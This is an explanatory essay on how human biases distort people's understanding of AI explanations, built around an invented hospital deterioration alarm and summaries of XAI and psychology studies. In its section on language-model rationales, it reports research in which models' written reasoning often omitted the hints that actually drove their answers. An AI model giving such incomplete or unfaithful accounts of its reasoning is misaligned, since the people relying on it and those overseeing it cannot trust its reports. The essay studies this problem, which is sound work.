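# Human biases in understanding AI explanations, and their effect on urgent, high-risk decisions

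## What an AI explanation is, and what it takes to understand one

An AI explanation is information that designers show with an AI system's output to tell the user why the system produced it. Many explanations appear in decision support systems, which advise a person, such as a doctor, pilot or loan officer, who makes the final decision. The field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) describes the field's working hypothesis that more transparent systems will better equip users to understand and therefore trust them. But trust only helps when the advice is good, and users have to judge that from the explanation, using ordinary human habits of thought.

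In this invented example, a hospital uses software that estimates, from each patient's measurements, the chance that the patient will deteriorate badly in the next twelve hours. An alarm sounds when the estimate reaches 20%. At three in the morning, it sounds for a man on a general ward. The screen shows an estimate of 30% and some reasons for it. The doctor on call has two minutes to decide whether to start treatment for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), order more tests, or let him sleep. The software is sometimes wrong, and the reasons are meant to help her notice when it is.

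### The forms an explanation takes

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) divides the common techniques into global explanations, which describe the overall logic of a model, and local ones, which account for a single output. The doctor needs a local explanation, which could take several forms.

Feature attribution gives each input a weight for its contribution to a single output. Suppose the average patient on the ward has an estimated risk of 10%. For one patient, the screen shows lactate +15 points, heart rate +8 and age −3. (Lactate is an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.) This patient's estimated risk is therefore 10 + 15 + 8 − 3 = 30%.

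These numbers describe the software's arithmetic, and people can easily read more into them. The +15 does not mean that lactate is causing the man's decline, or that lowering it with a drug would make him safer. The −3 does not mean that age protects him; he may be younger than the average patient used as the baseline. The weights also don't show whether the 30% is right, because they would add up the same way if his true risk were 3%.

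Attribution methods can also mislead in a less obvious way, because they often leave out interactions and correlations between inputs (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, *Why do explanations fail?*, 2024). Suppose that high lactate alone would raise the estimate by 8 points and a fast heart rate alone by 1, but the two together raise it by 23. An attribution method needs a convention for splitting the 23 points. SHAP, a widely used method, averages over the orders in which the inputs could enter the calculation. Lactate adds 8 points if it enters first and 22 if it enters after heart rate, which averages to 15. Heart rate adds 1 or 15, which averages to 8. These averages are the weights on the screen. But if the lactate reading were normal and everything else stayed the same, the estimate would fall by 22 points, to 8%, rather than by 15. LIME, the other popular method, rests on different assumptions,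 so Bove and colleagues expect its weights to differ from SHAP's even when both methods are faithful to the model.

The screen could instead show similar past cases, such as four earlier patients with readings like his, all of whom deteriorated. In the usual method, as Ma describes it, the software searches its training data for the nearest cases *with the same label* as the case it has to explain. The search therefore excludes patients who recovered, so the fact that all four deteriorated is weaker evidence than it looks.

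A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different output, such as "the alarm would not have sounded if lactate had been normal." In the example, the same is true of heart rate, because a normal heart rate would have lowered the software's estimate to 15%, which is also below the threshold. A screen with room for only one counterfactual will draw the doctor's attention to only one of these two measurements.

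A rule might read "if lactate is above 4 and heart rate above 110, then high risk". Sometimes the rule is the model itself. In other systems, a second algorithm derives the rule afterwards to approximate a far more complicated model. Both kinds of rule look identical on a screen.

Last, a language model could write a rationale, such as "Rising lactate with a fast heart rate suggests early sepsis, so reassess now." Of the five forms, this is the most like a colleague's note, but its format does the least to ensure that it reflects the calculation behind the alarm.

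### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the system's output, and plausible if it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg set out this distinction in 2020. They also made the point that faithfulness comes in degrees, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts. Suppose the estimate rose mostly because a nurse had ordered an unscheduled blood test, which in the hospital's old records usually meant that somebody was already worried. An explanation about lactate and sepsis would then be plausible, even medically sound, but unfaithful. The doctor would take it as independent evidence from the patient's blood, although the estimate mostly reflected the nurse's concern.

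*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that a language model can make a wrong prediction and still give a faithful explanation of how it got there. Such an explanation can still help the doctor. If it shows that the alarm rests on a blood sample she knows the laboratory mishandled, she can dismiss the alarm.

Nobody can observe a large model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may measure different things. One test scrambles the model's internal weights. If the explanations stay the same, they didn't describe how the model works. In another test, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), an observer sees the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly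 altered question. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction, and the paper reports that language models' explanations of their own answers do. However, *State over Tokens* (2025) cites studies in which a model's written reasoning reads like a logical derivation but omits factors that affected the answer. Both findings can be true, because an explanation can be accurate enough to improve predictions on average and still omit what mattered in a particular case.

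Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on what makes an explanation plausible to people, and argued that the experts who build models are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. One of the main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened *instead of* another. The weights on the ward screen explain why the figure is 30% instead of the average patient's 10%. The doctor may be asking why the alarm sounded now when the same man was fine at midnight, and nothing on the screen shows her that the weights answer a different question.

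People also rarely expect a complete set of causes and instead select one or two, so a list of three inputs can seem complete even when the software used sixty. They find causes more satisfying than statistical relationships, which may be why they so readily mistake a weight for a cause. And they treat explanation as a conversation in which the speaker chooses what this particular listener needs to know. A colleague who mentioned lactate would have chosen it that way, but software does this only if its designers built it in.

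### Five outcomes, measured separately

Bove and colleagues hold that a successful explanation needs an accurate model, a faithful explainer that meets the user's needs, and a user who understands and uses the result. Studies of users' understanding and use of explanations measure several different things, which reports often fail to distinguish.

| Outcome | What it is | How researchers measure it |
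|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | What the user can correctly infer about the system or the case | Questions with right answers, such as what the software would output if lactate were normal |
| Satisfaction | Whether the user likes the explanation and finds it clear or helpful | Ratings, or a choice between two versions |
| Trust | An attitude: the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain | Agreement with statements such as "I trust this AI" |
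| Reliance | Behaviour: acting on the advice | Whether, and how far, people move towards the advice after seeing it |
| Decision quality | Whether the final decision is right | Accuracy against a known answer, ideally split by whether the AI was right |

For numerical judgments, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If the doctor first puts the man's risk at 10%, sees 30% and settles on 25%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. This doesn't measure whether she was right to move. Judging that requires distinguishing overreliance, which is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, from underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Trust and reliance can also differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis,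 2026) points out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A junior doctor at three in the morning could be in that position.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed how far the measures can diverge. Participants recruited online looked at 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right three times in four. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, with 183 people in the analysis, participants predicted what the AI would decide, which is a proxy task commonly used in place of real use. In the other, with 102 people, participants made their own decision about the fat, and 65 of them had both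 the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Own decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the similar plates, so a designer relying on that task would have chosen them. When people made their own decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient list, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between the two explanations.

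Much of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy. People who saw explanations got 74% right, more than those who saw only recommendations (68%) or had no AI (46%), but slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation without reading anything.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that differences in mental effort caused the reversal. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and take the advice. Participants in the proxy task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. When 11 further people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as the proxy group had, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations. The mental-effort account is a reasonable reading of the data, but the experiments did not test it directly.

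These were short online tasks in which a mistake hurt no one, and they predate today's language models. But the general warning has held up. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so there is much less evidence on trained professionals.

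### Shortcuts, biases and two speeds of thought

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that uses part of the available information to reach a judgment quickly. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, and it often results from using a heuristic in a setting where it does not fit. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) illustrates the link with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works, but they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. These errors are a bias rather than carelessness because they depart in a predictable direction from a standard, the correct distance.

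Dual-process theories are the usual account of why people depend on shortcuts. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) argues that autonomous Type 1 processes supply a default response, which Type 2 reasoning may then change. Type 2 reasoning depends on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and it lets them think through hypothetical situations. On the ward, a clinician who sees high lactate and a fast pulse might think of sepsis by default, and would need Type 2 reasoning to consider what else could produce the same readings.

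Evans and Stanovich argue that either type of thinking can produce right or wrong answers, and that speed is only a typical correlate of Type 1. They call it a fallacy that fast thinking makes the mistakes and slow thinking corrects them, as popular retellings claim. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, goes further. He reviews the evidence and finds no solid ground for assuming that intuition can't reach the correct answer in problems like the following. One tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and another holds 100 marbles, 9 of them red. Many people who want a red marble draw from the larger tray, although its odds are worse (9% against 10%). The standard account holds that choosing the smaller tray requires deliberation. An experienced doctor's instant answer may well be right, and taking longer doesn't guarantee a correct one.

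The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a more basic objection, that shortcuts are often better than the elaborate methods critics treat as the standard. His example in *Why Heuristics Work* (Gigerenzer, 2008) is splitting savings equally among the available funds. In a comparison across seven investment problems, none of 12 optimisation methods beat this rule, because they were fitted to chance patterns in ten years of past data. With 50 assets, they would have needed about 500 years of data to beat it. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, describe a similar case in medicine, a scheme that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the patient is older than 62.5, and how much older makes no difference.

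Gigerenzer calls the fit between a shortcut and its setting ecological rationality. On this view, a heuristic is judged by where it works, rather than as good or bad in general. Suppose the doctor believes the alarm whenever the listed reasons would worry her too. That is sensible if the software's false alarms tend to come with odd reasons. If false alarms come with reasons as convincing as those for true ones, the shortcut doesn't help her tell them apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two 2026 studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong, so the shortcut may fail when the reasons are written rationales.

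Biases also arise outside clinical decisions. In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) reviewed 37 papers from a corpus of 285 and identified four ways biases and explanations interact. According to a summary by Brand (2023), they found 53 biases but often prefer to call them "explanatory heuristics", since many are just how people explain things and need not lead to error.

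Human habits shape the design of explanations, for instance when developers make them interactive because people expect an exchange. Habits also distort evaluation. In a user study, personal preferences or a failure to notice a change on the screen can make a method look better or worse than it is. Explanations can reduce a bias by tempering a new user's inflated expectations of the software, but they can also make a bias worse, because checking an explanation takes effort and a doctor with two minutes may accept or ignore an alarm without using the explanation.

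## The feeling of having understood

A doctor who reads the reasons beside an alarm usually feels that she has understood them, or that she hasn't. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, calls this feeling the sense of understanding and says people use it to decide when to stop looking for more information. They need some such signal because understanding almost anything completely would take too long. But people can have the feeling without the understanding, so a doctor with two minutes may stop looking before she has understood the reasons.

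### Rating, explaining and rating again

The illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002, is people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell when they rated themselves again, and Ylikoski reports that many were shocked by their own ignorance.

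*Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* (Wilson and Marsh, 2023) repeated the core of the experiment with 51 students and five devices. The average rating dropped from 4.23 before explaining to 3.54 after. The effect varied a good deal between devices. For the zipper, 65% of the students lowered their rating, but for the flush toilet, 39% lowered it and 31% raised it.

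This is narrower than general overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil found that people judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. Keil suggests four reasons, which Ylikoski summarises. People confuse what they know with what they can work out by looking at the object. They understand what a part such as a car's brakes does, and assume they also know how it works. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't check theirs against it. And they rarely have to explain how things work, so they have little experience of failing to do so.

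The ward screen can encourage at least the first two mistakes. "Lactate +15" stays on the screen for as long as the doctor needs it, and a doctor who can name the input may feel that they know how the software uses it.

Wilson and Marsh also looked at what breaks the illusion. Students' ratings fell further when they thought their explanation was incomplete or lacked important parts, and when it contained fewer causal links. Their beliefs about its accuracy did not significantly affect the ratings. If people are alerted by gaps in their own explanations, AI explanations pose a problem, because the reader doesn't write them and so never has to discover which steps she couldn't have supplied.

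The illusion may partly come from people misunderstanding the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Everyday language blurs the two. Somebody who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. People who first rate their understanding highly may therefore be correctly reporting that they can use the device, in which case the later drop in ratings would be weaker evidence of self-deception. The doctor would still be at risk, because she could mistake knowing how to use the alarm for knowing when it goes wrong.

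### The same experiment with AI explanations

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted the procedure to AI. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and the software shaded each input red or blue according to its SHAP weight. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the baseline of 32%. Participants could also load more requests, or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

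The researchers studied 40 people from a university mailing list, whom they supervised individually over video calls, and 107 unsupervised online workers. The online group first spent five minutes studying the model's predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant knowing which inputs mattered more than others, and a 7 meant also knowing how much each value mattered and how the inputs interacted.

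| Average self-rating | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations, and the group's average rating was lower than before they had seen any explanation.

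A poor score would lower most people's confidence, so the final drop in confidence is weak evidence by itself. The scores are better evidence, but the test was hard. Six of the questions asked participants to choose the correct fifth of the risk scale, and the online group was off by an average of 1.22 of these bands, compared with 1.7 for guessing. They had learned something about the model, but much less than they needed to predict it reliably.

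It seems more worrying that the feeling lasted in the online group. In the original experiments, writing an explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding. Here it lowered the supervised group's ratings significantly but hardly changed the online group's. The online workers had spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 for the supervised group, and had also spent less time writing. The two groups differed in other ways, so the study can't show that haste was the cause. Still, a doctor responding to an alarm on a night shift has nobody supervising her reading and no test score to show her how well she has understood.

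Chromik and colleagues distinguish the illusion of explanatory depth from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate their performance. The illusion affects almost everyone, so hiring competent staff would not remove it.

### What creates the feeling

Sometimes the mere presence of a reason is enough. In a classic experiment from 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. For a small favour, 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason, 94% when they heard a real one, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which says nothing. Psychologists call such an empty reason placebic, after the placebo. (When the favour was larger, the empty reason worked no better than none.)

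In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested placebic explanations in software that recommended meals. They split thirty people into three groups, which received no explanations, real explanations or placebic ones. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. With about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it measured trust rather than comprehension.

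In an experiment for a master's thesis on how jurors interpret new information, Jones (2018) had participants read about a supposedly new scientific finding. Those who were told that experts understood the finding well came to believe that they understood it too, though they received no further information about it. On the ward, a panel headed "Why this alarm?" could have the same effect before the doctor reads the explanation, because the heading implies that somebody knows why the alarm went off. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge.

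Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people language models' answers to questions, with explanations, and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. The study measured confidence in an answer and didn't isolate the effect of fluency, which is harder to vary without changing the content. But a language model can easily produce fluent text at any length, so neither fluency nor length is much evidence that an answer is well-founded.

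*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan et al., 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI responded to simulated robots that explained their actions, one of them only in numbers. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, for almost opposite reasons. People with AI training assumed the numbers would help them diagnose the robot, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant. People without it took their own failure to follow the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence. Technical training may therefore change the reason for the mistake without preventing it. Chromik and colleagues cite earlier work in which even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

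### Felt and tested understanding

If these cues can raise the feeling of understanding on their own, the obvious check is to ask people how well they understand and then test them. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) did this with 400 adults in France, who imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. A hundred received no explanation. Another hundred saw a points system in which each input earned a fixed number of points and the total decided the loan, so the explanation was the model itself. For the other two groups, the algorithm was a neural network. One group saw Shapley weights (the kind SHAP produces), and the other saw counterfactuals that gave the loan amount and the loan duration at which the refusal would have become an approval.

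Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they understood the algorithm, whether they could change their application to get the loan, and whether they could predict the result for a different application. They then answered two questions on each of these three points.

| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley weights | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
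| Knew what counted for or against them (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Felt able to change the result (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Chose the right change (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt able to predict other cases (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Predicted other cases (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The Shapley weights did what they were designed to do. People who saw them were the best at saying which inputs had helped or hurt the application. They also felt significantly more able to change the result, and there they were wrong, because they chose the right change hardly more often than people who had seen nothing. A weight reports how much an input contributed at its present value. It doesn't say what would happen at another value, which is what an applicant has to know before applying again. (Other misreadings of rules and numbers are the subject of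 the next section.)

The group given counterfactual explanations was worse at predicting other cases than the group given no explanation, although they felt they were better at it. John-Mathews suggests that the explanation drew their attention to the two inputs it mentioned and away from the rest.

Some of the correct answers were odd. The way to improve the application was to ask for *more* money, 3,500 euros instead of 1,500, and owning life insurance would have counted against the applicant. Anyone relying on common sense would get both wrong, which probably explains some of the very low scores. It would be unfair to blame the explanations for the model's oddity, but one of the main reasons users need explanations is to see where a model departs from common sense.

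Technical users also have trouble understanding explanations, especially in borderline cases. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and mathematics on a model that sorted Boston homes into price classes. Participants studied three examples explained by either LIME or SHAP, then answered questions about new ones. With SHAP, they understood significantly less when the new home was close to the boundary between two classes. On the ward, the equivalent is a patient with a predicted risk of 21% when the alarm sounds at 20%, and doctors often most need the reasons in such cases.

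In this study, adding counterfactuals and examples of the model's mistakes improved people's predictions. This doesn't necessarily contradict John-Mathews, since these participants had technical training and saw the counterfactuals in addition to other explanations.

In a trial run before the main study, Jalali and colleagues also found that participants who saw a label such as "crime rate" tended to apply their own ideas about crime and house prices instead of reading the explanation. The researchers had to rename the inputs F1 to F5 to get participants to read it. A doctor can't have "lactate" renamed, and she knows far more about lactate than those participants knew about Boston. She could easily mistake her understanding of sepsis for an understanding of the software.

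### When a language model writes the reasons

Shapley weights must at least add up to the output, but a written rationale has no comparable constraint. It can be long, fluent and medically sensible and still leave out whatever produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails.

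In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often such omissions happen. They gave language models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch, so a faithful account of its reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. The accounts that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader who took length as a sign of care would often have trusted the unfaithful ones.

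Those models date from early 2025 and are well behind today's, and the researchers chose the hints to make omissions easy to detect. The rates may be quite different for a current model advising on a patient. The 2026 finding that models' explanations help observers predict their answers also shows that such text carries real information. But the hint experiment does establish that a reader can't detect the omission by reading closely, because nothing in the text reveals it. Bove and colleagues sum up the user's position with "I understand — but should I?", and argue that developers should test faithfulness first, which doesn't require any users.

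This also makes comprehension harder to test. In the earlier example, the estimate rose because of a nurse's unscheduled blood test. A doctor who takes in the whole explanation about lactate and sepsis will do well on questions about that rationale, so only questions about the software, which the doctor will answer badly, would expose the problem.

### Predicting without being able to explain

Suppose a nurse has worked with the alarm for a year. She can't say what "+15" means or repeat the reasons on the screen, but she can usually tell whether an alarm is false. Does she understand the software?

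The nurse's record needs checking first. If seven alarms in ten are false, someone who calls every alarm false will be right 70% of the time without being able to tell true alarms from false ones. Her record therefore has to show that she recognises the true alarms as well.

Ylikoski argues that understanding is an ability rather than a feeling or a mental picture, and that people can show it by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. On this account, a clinician who can predict what an AI system will do understands a good deal about it, even if she can't put that knowledge into words. Scientists also have to put their knowledge into words, but clinicians on a ward at night have less need to.

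Whether she understands the *explanation* is a separate question. A simple test is to hide the reasons and see whether her predictions get worse. If they don't, she learned about the software from a year of alarms, and the explanation contributed nothing.

Her understanding may also be shallow. Ylikoski measures depth partly by the range of circumstances in which a person's predictions hold. Perhaps she has noticed that alarms soon after physiotherapy are usually false, but doesn't know that exercise can raise both lactate and heart rate. She then wouldn't expect a false alarm for a patient who had just had a seizure, which can also raise both. A software update could make her rule useless without her noticing. She also couldn't give the doctor on the phone any reason to ignore the alarm except her own track record.

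A nurse who can tell a false alarm from a true one understands something that matters for the decision, even if she can't restate the AI's explanation. If the hospital tested its staff by asking them to restate the explanation, she would fail, while a doctor who can recite the reasons but can't recognize a false alarm would pass without having that understanding.

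## Misreading rules, weights and probabilities

A doctor can read a faithful explanation carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. She might see that a rule has never been wrong and overlook that it has only ever applied to three patients. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, took twenty biases from psychology and worked out how each might distort the reading of a rule that software has learned from data. (Two of the twenty, confirmation bias and the pull of first impressions, belong to the next section.)

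Software often prints two figures beside such a rule. The first is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions for which the prediction came true. In rule learning this is called "confidence", but "accuracy" is a safer word because the figure doesn't measure how sure anyone feels. The second is support, the number of cases in which the conditions and the prediction both held.

Kliegr and colleagues warn that the results they apply come from general psychology, and that researchers still need to test them on machine learning. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports some of these tests, in five online experiments with 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The researchers chose rules about subjects such as films and mushrooms so that people could understand a rule without knowing whether it was true.

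### A perfect record in three cases

A perfect record on three cases is weak evidence that a rule is reliable, even though 3 out of 3 (100%) looks better than 180 out of 200 (90%). A rule no better than a coin toss has a one in eight chance of being right three times in a row, so if software tries 1,000 such rules on three cases each, about 125 will have perfect records.

The Laplace estimate allows for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For s successes in n cases, it gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). Rule A gets 4/5, or 80%, and rule B gets 181/202, or about 90%, so B is the better choice.

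The estimate assumes that, before any data, every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely. On that assumption, there is still about a 35% chance that A is the better rule. If the doctor had good reason to expect the hospital's rules to be right about 95% of the time, she would be justified in preferring A, because its three successes are consistent with that rate and B's long record suggests that B falls short of it. She would be wrong to prefer A just because 100% is higher than 90%.

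Psychologists call this mistake insensitivity to sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the newborns were boys. The small hospital would, because percentages vary more when there are fewer births, but only 22% of participants chose it. Most thought the two hospitals would have about the same number.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the same bias with 32 pairs of rules about film ratings. When people saw each rule's accuracy and the number of films supporting it, they tended to prefer the more accurate rule (Kendall's τ = 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship). The number of films had no significant effect (τ = −0.08). A group that saw the rules without these figures showed no preference based on accuracy or number of films, so the first group's preference evidently came from seeing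 the accuracy figures.

This doesn't show how often people chose the worse rule. In the paper's printed example, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films and the other for 29 of 55. Their Laplace estimates are 52.1% and 52.6%, so a reader who went by accuracy alone would still have chosen the better rule. Ignoring the sample size matters most when the sample is tiny, as with rule A.

### Longer rules and fuller stories

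The conjunction fallacy is the belief that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of participants chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist. Kliegr and colleagues cite one study in which paying for correct answers reduced the error rate from 58% to 33%, and another in which payment helped only after the problem was simplified.

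On the ward, "sepsis from a urinary infection" could seem more likely than "sepsis" because it gives a fuller account of the patient's illness. A language model can easily add such details to a written rationale.

Adding a condition to a rule can make it more accurate, though the rule then covers fewer patients. Suppose 400 of the ward's last 1,000 patients had high lactate, and 80 of them (20%) deteriorated. Of the 200 who also had a fast heart rate, 60 (30%) deteriorated. Preferring a longer rule is therefore a bias only if people find length itself convincing.

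Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this by pairing short and long rules that covered about the same number of cases and were mostly similar in accuracy. In one pair, the short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The researchers collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs from 258 people, who said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. A positive τ in the table means that people preferred longer rules.

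| Subject of the rules | Judgments | τ | τ after screening for "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) | not reported |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) | not reported |

The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether people misread the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" can include guests who were only one or the other. In earlier research on the Linda problem, about a quarter of participants took "and" to cover people who fitted either description. Anyone who reads a rule that way will think each added condition brings in more cases, when it actually excludes some. The experiment therefore added test questions about rules whose conditions could not both be true, and kept only people who passed.

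Among those people, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but persisted for mushrooms. Misreading "and" may therefore explain part of the effect. However, the share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained may have been more careful readers.

In this work, people found longer rules more plausible in only two of four subject areas, so Bove and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that people find longer explanations more plausible. There was no sign that people preferred shorter rules, though designers often assume they do. Fürnkranz and colleagues also mention a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected machine-learned rules for being too short. The experts may have been right if the rules ignored symptoms they knew to be important.

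A single highly relevant condition may affect how plausible a rule seems more than the rule's length does. In another experiment, rules about cities and films tended to seem more plausible if they contained at least one condition that people rated as highly relevant to the prediction. A doctor might accept a rule because it mentions lactate, without thinking much about its other conditions.

### Base rates and reversed probabilities

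In a classic experiment on base-rate neglect, Kahneman and Tversky described a person drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers and asked participants whether the person was an engineer or a lawyer. They relied mostly on the description and paid little attention to how many engineers and lawyers the group contained.

Suppose that 100 of the ward's 1,000 patients deteriorated in all. High lactate with a fast heart rate occurred in 60 of these 100 and in 140 of the other 900, so a patient with both signs had a 60 in 200 chance of deteriorating, or 30%. Now suppose that only 10 in 1,000 patients deteriorate in a day-surgery unit, but that the signs are as common there as on the ward, both among patients who deteriorate and among those who don't. Of the patients with both signs, 6 would deteriorate and 154 would not, so the chance falls to about 4%. A doctor who judges by how much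 the readings look like sepsis will be equally worried in both places.

The same numbers can lead to another mistake, which Kliegr and colleagues call confusion of the inverse. On the general ward, 60% of the patients who deteriorated had both signs, but only 30% of those with both signs deteriorated. If the explanation reads "60% of deteriorating patients showed this pattern", a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that this patient has a 60% chance of deteriorating. In one psychological study, about half of the participants mostly gave estimates that matched the inverse probability.

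Kliegr and colleagues infer from psychology that people make both errors when reading AI explanations. They treat a rule's support as its base rate and predict that readers will focus too much on accuracy and too little on support. But insensitivity to sample size leads to the same prediction, so the film experiment can't separate the two biases. Support also isn't a base rate in the usual sense. The doctor needs to know how many patients on her ward deteriorate overall, and she can't get that from either figure beside the rule.

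The review's summary table recommends training in probability theory to stop people from reversing conditional probabilities, but its text cites a study in which such training didn't work. There is better evidence for stating counts, such as "60 of 200 patients".

### Cases that come easily to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether the letter R appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. About 70% of participants wrongly said the first, presumably because words that start with R are easier to recall. Later work found that ease of recall is enough to sway people, whether or not they count the examples.

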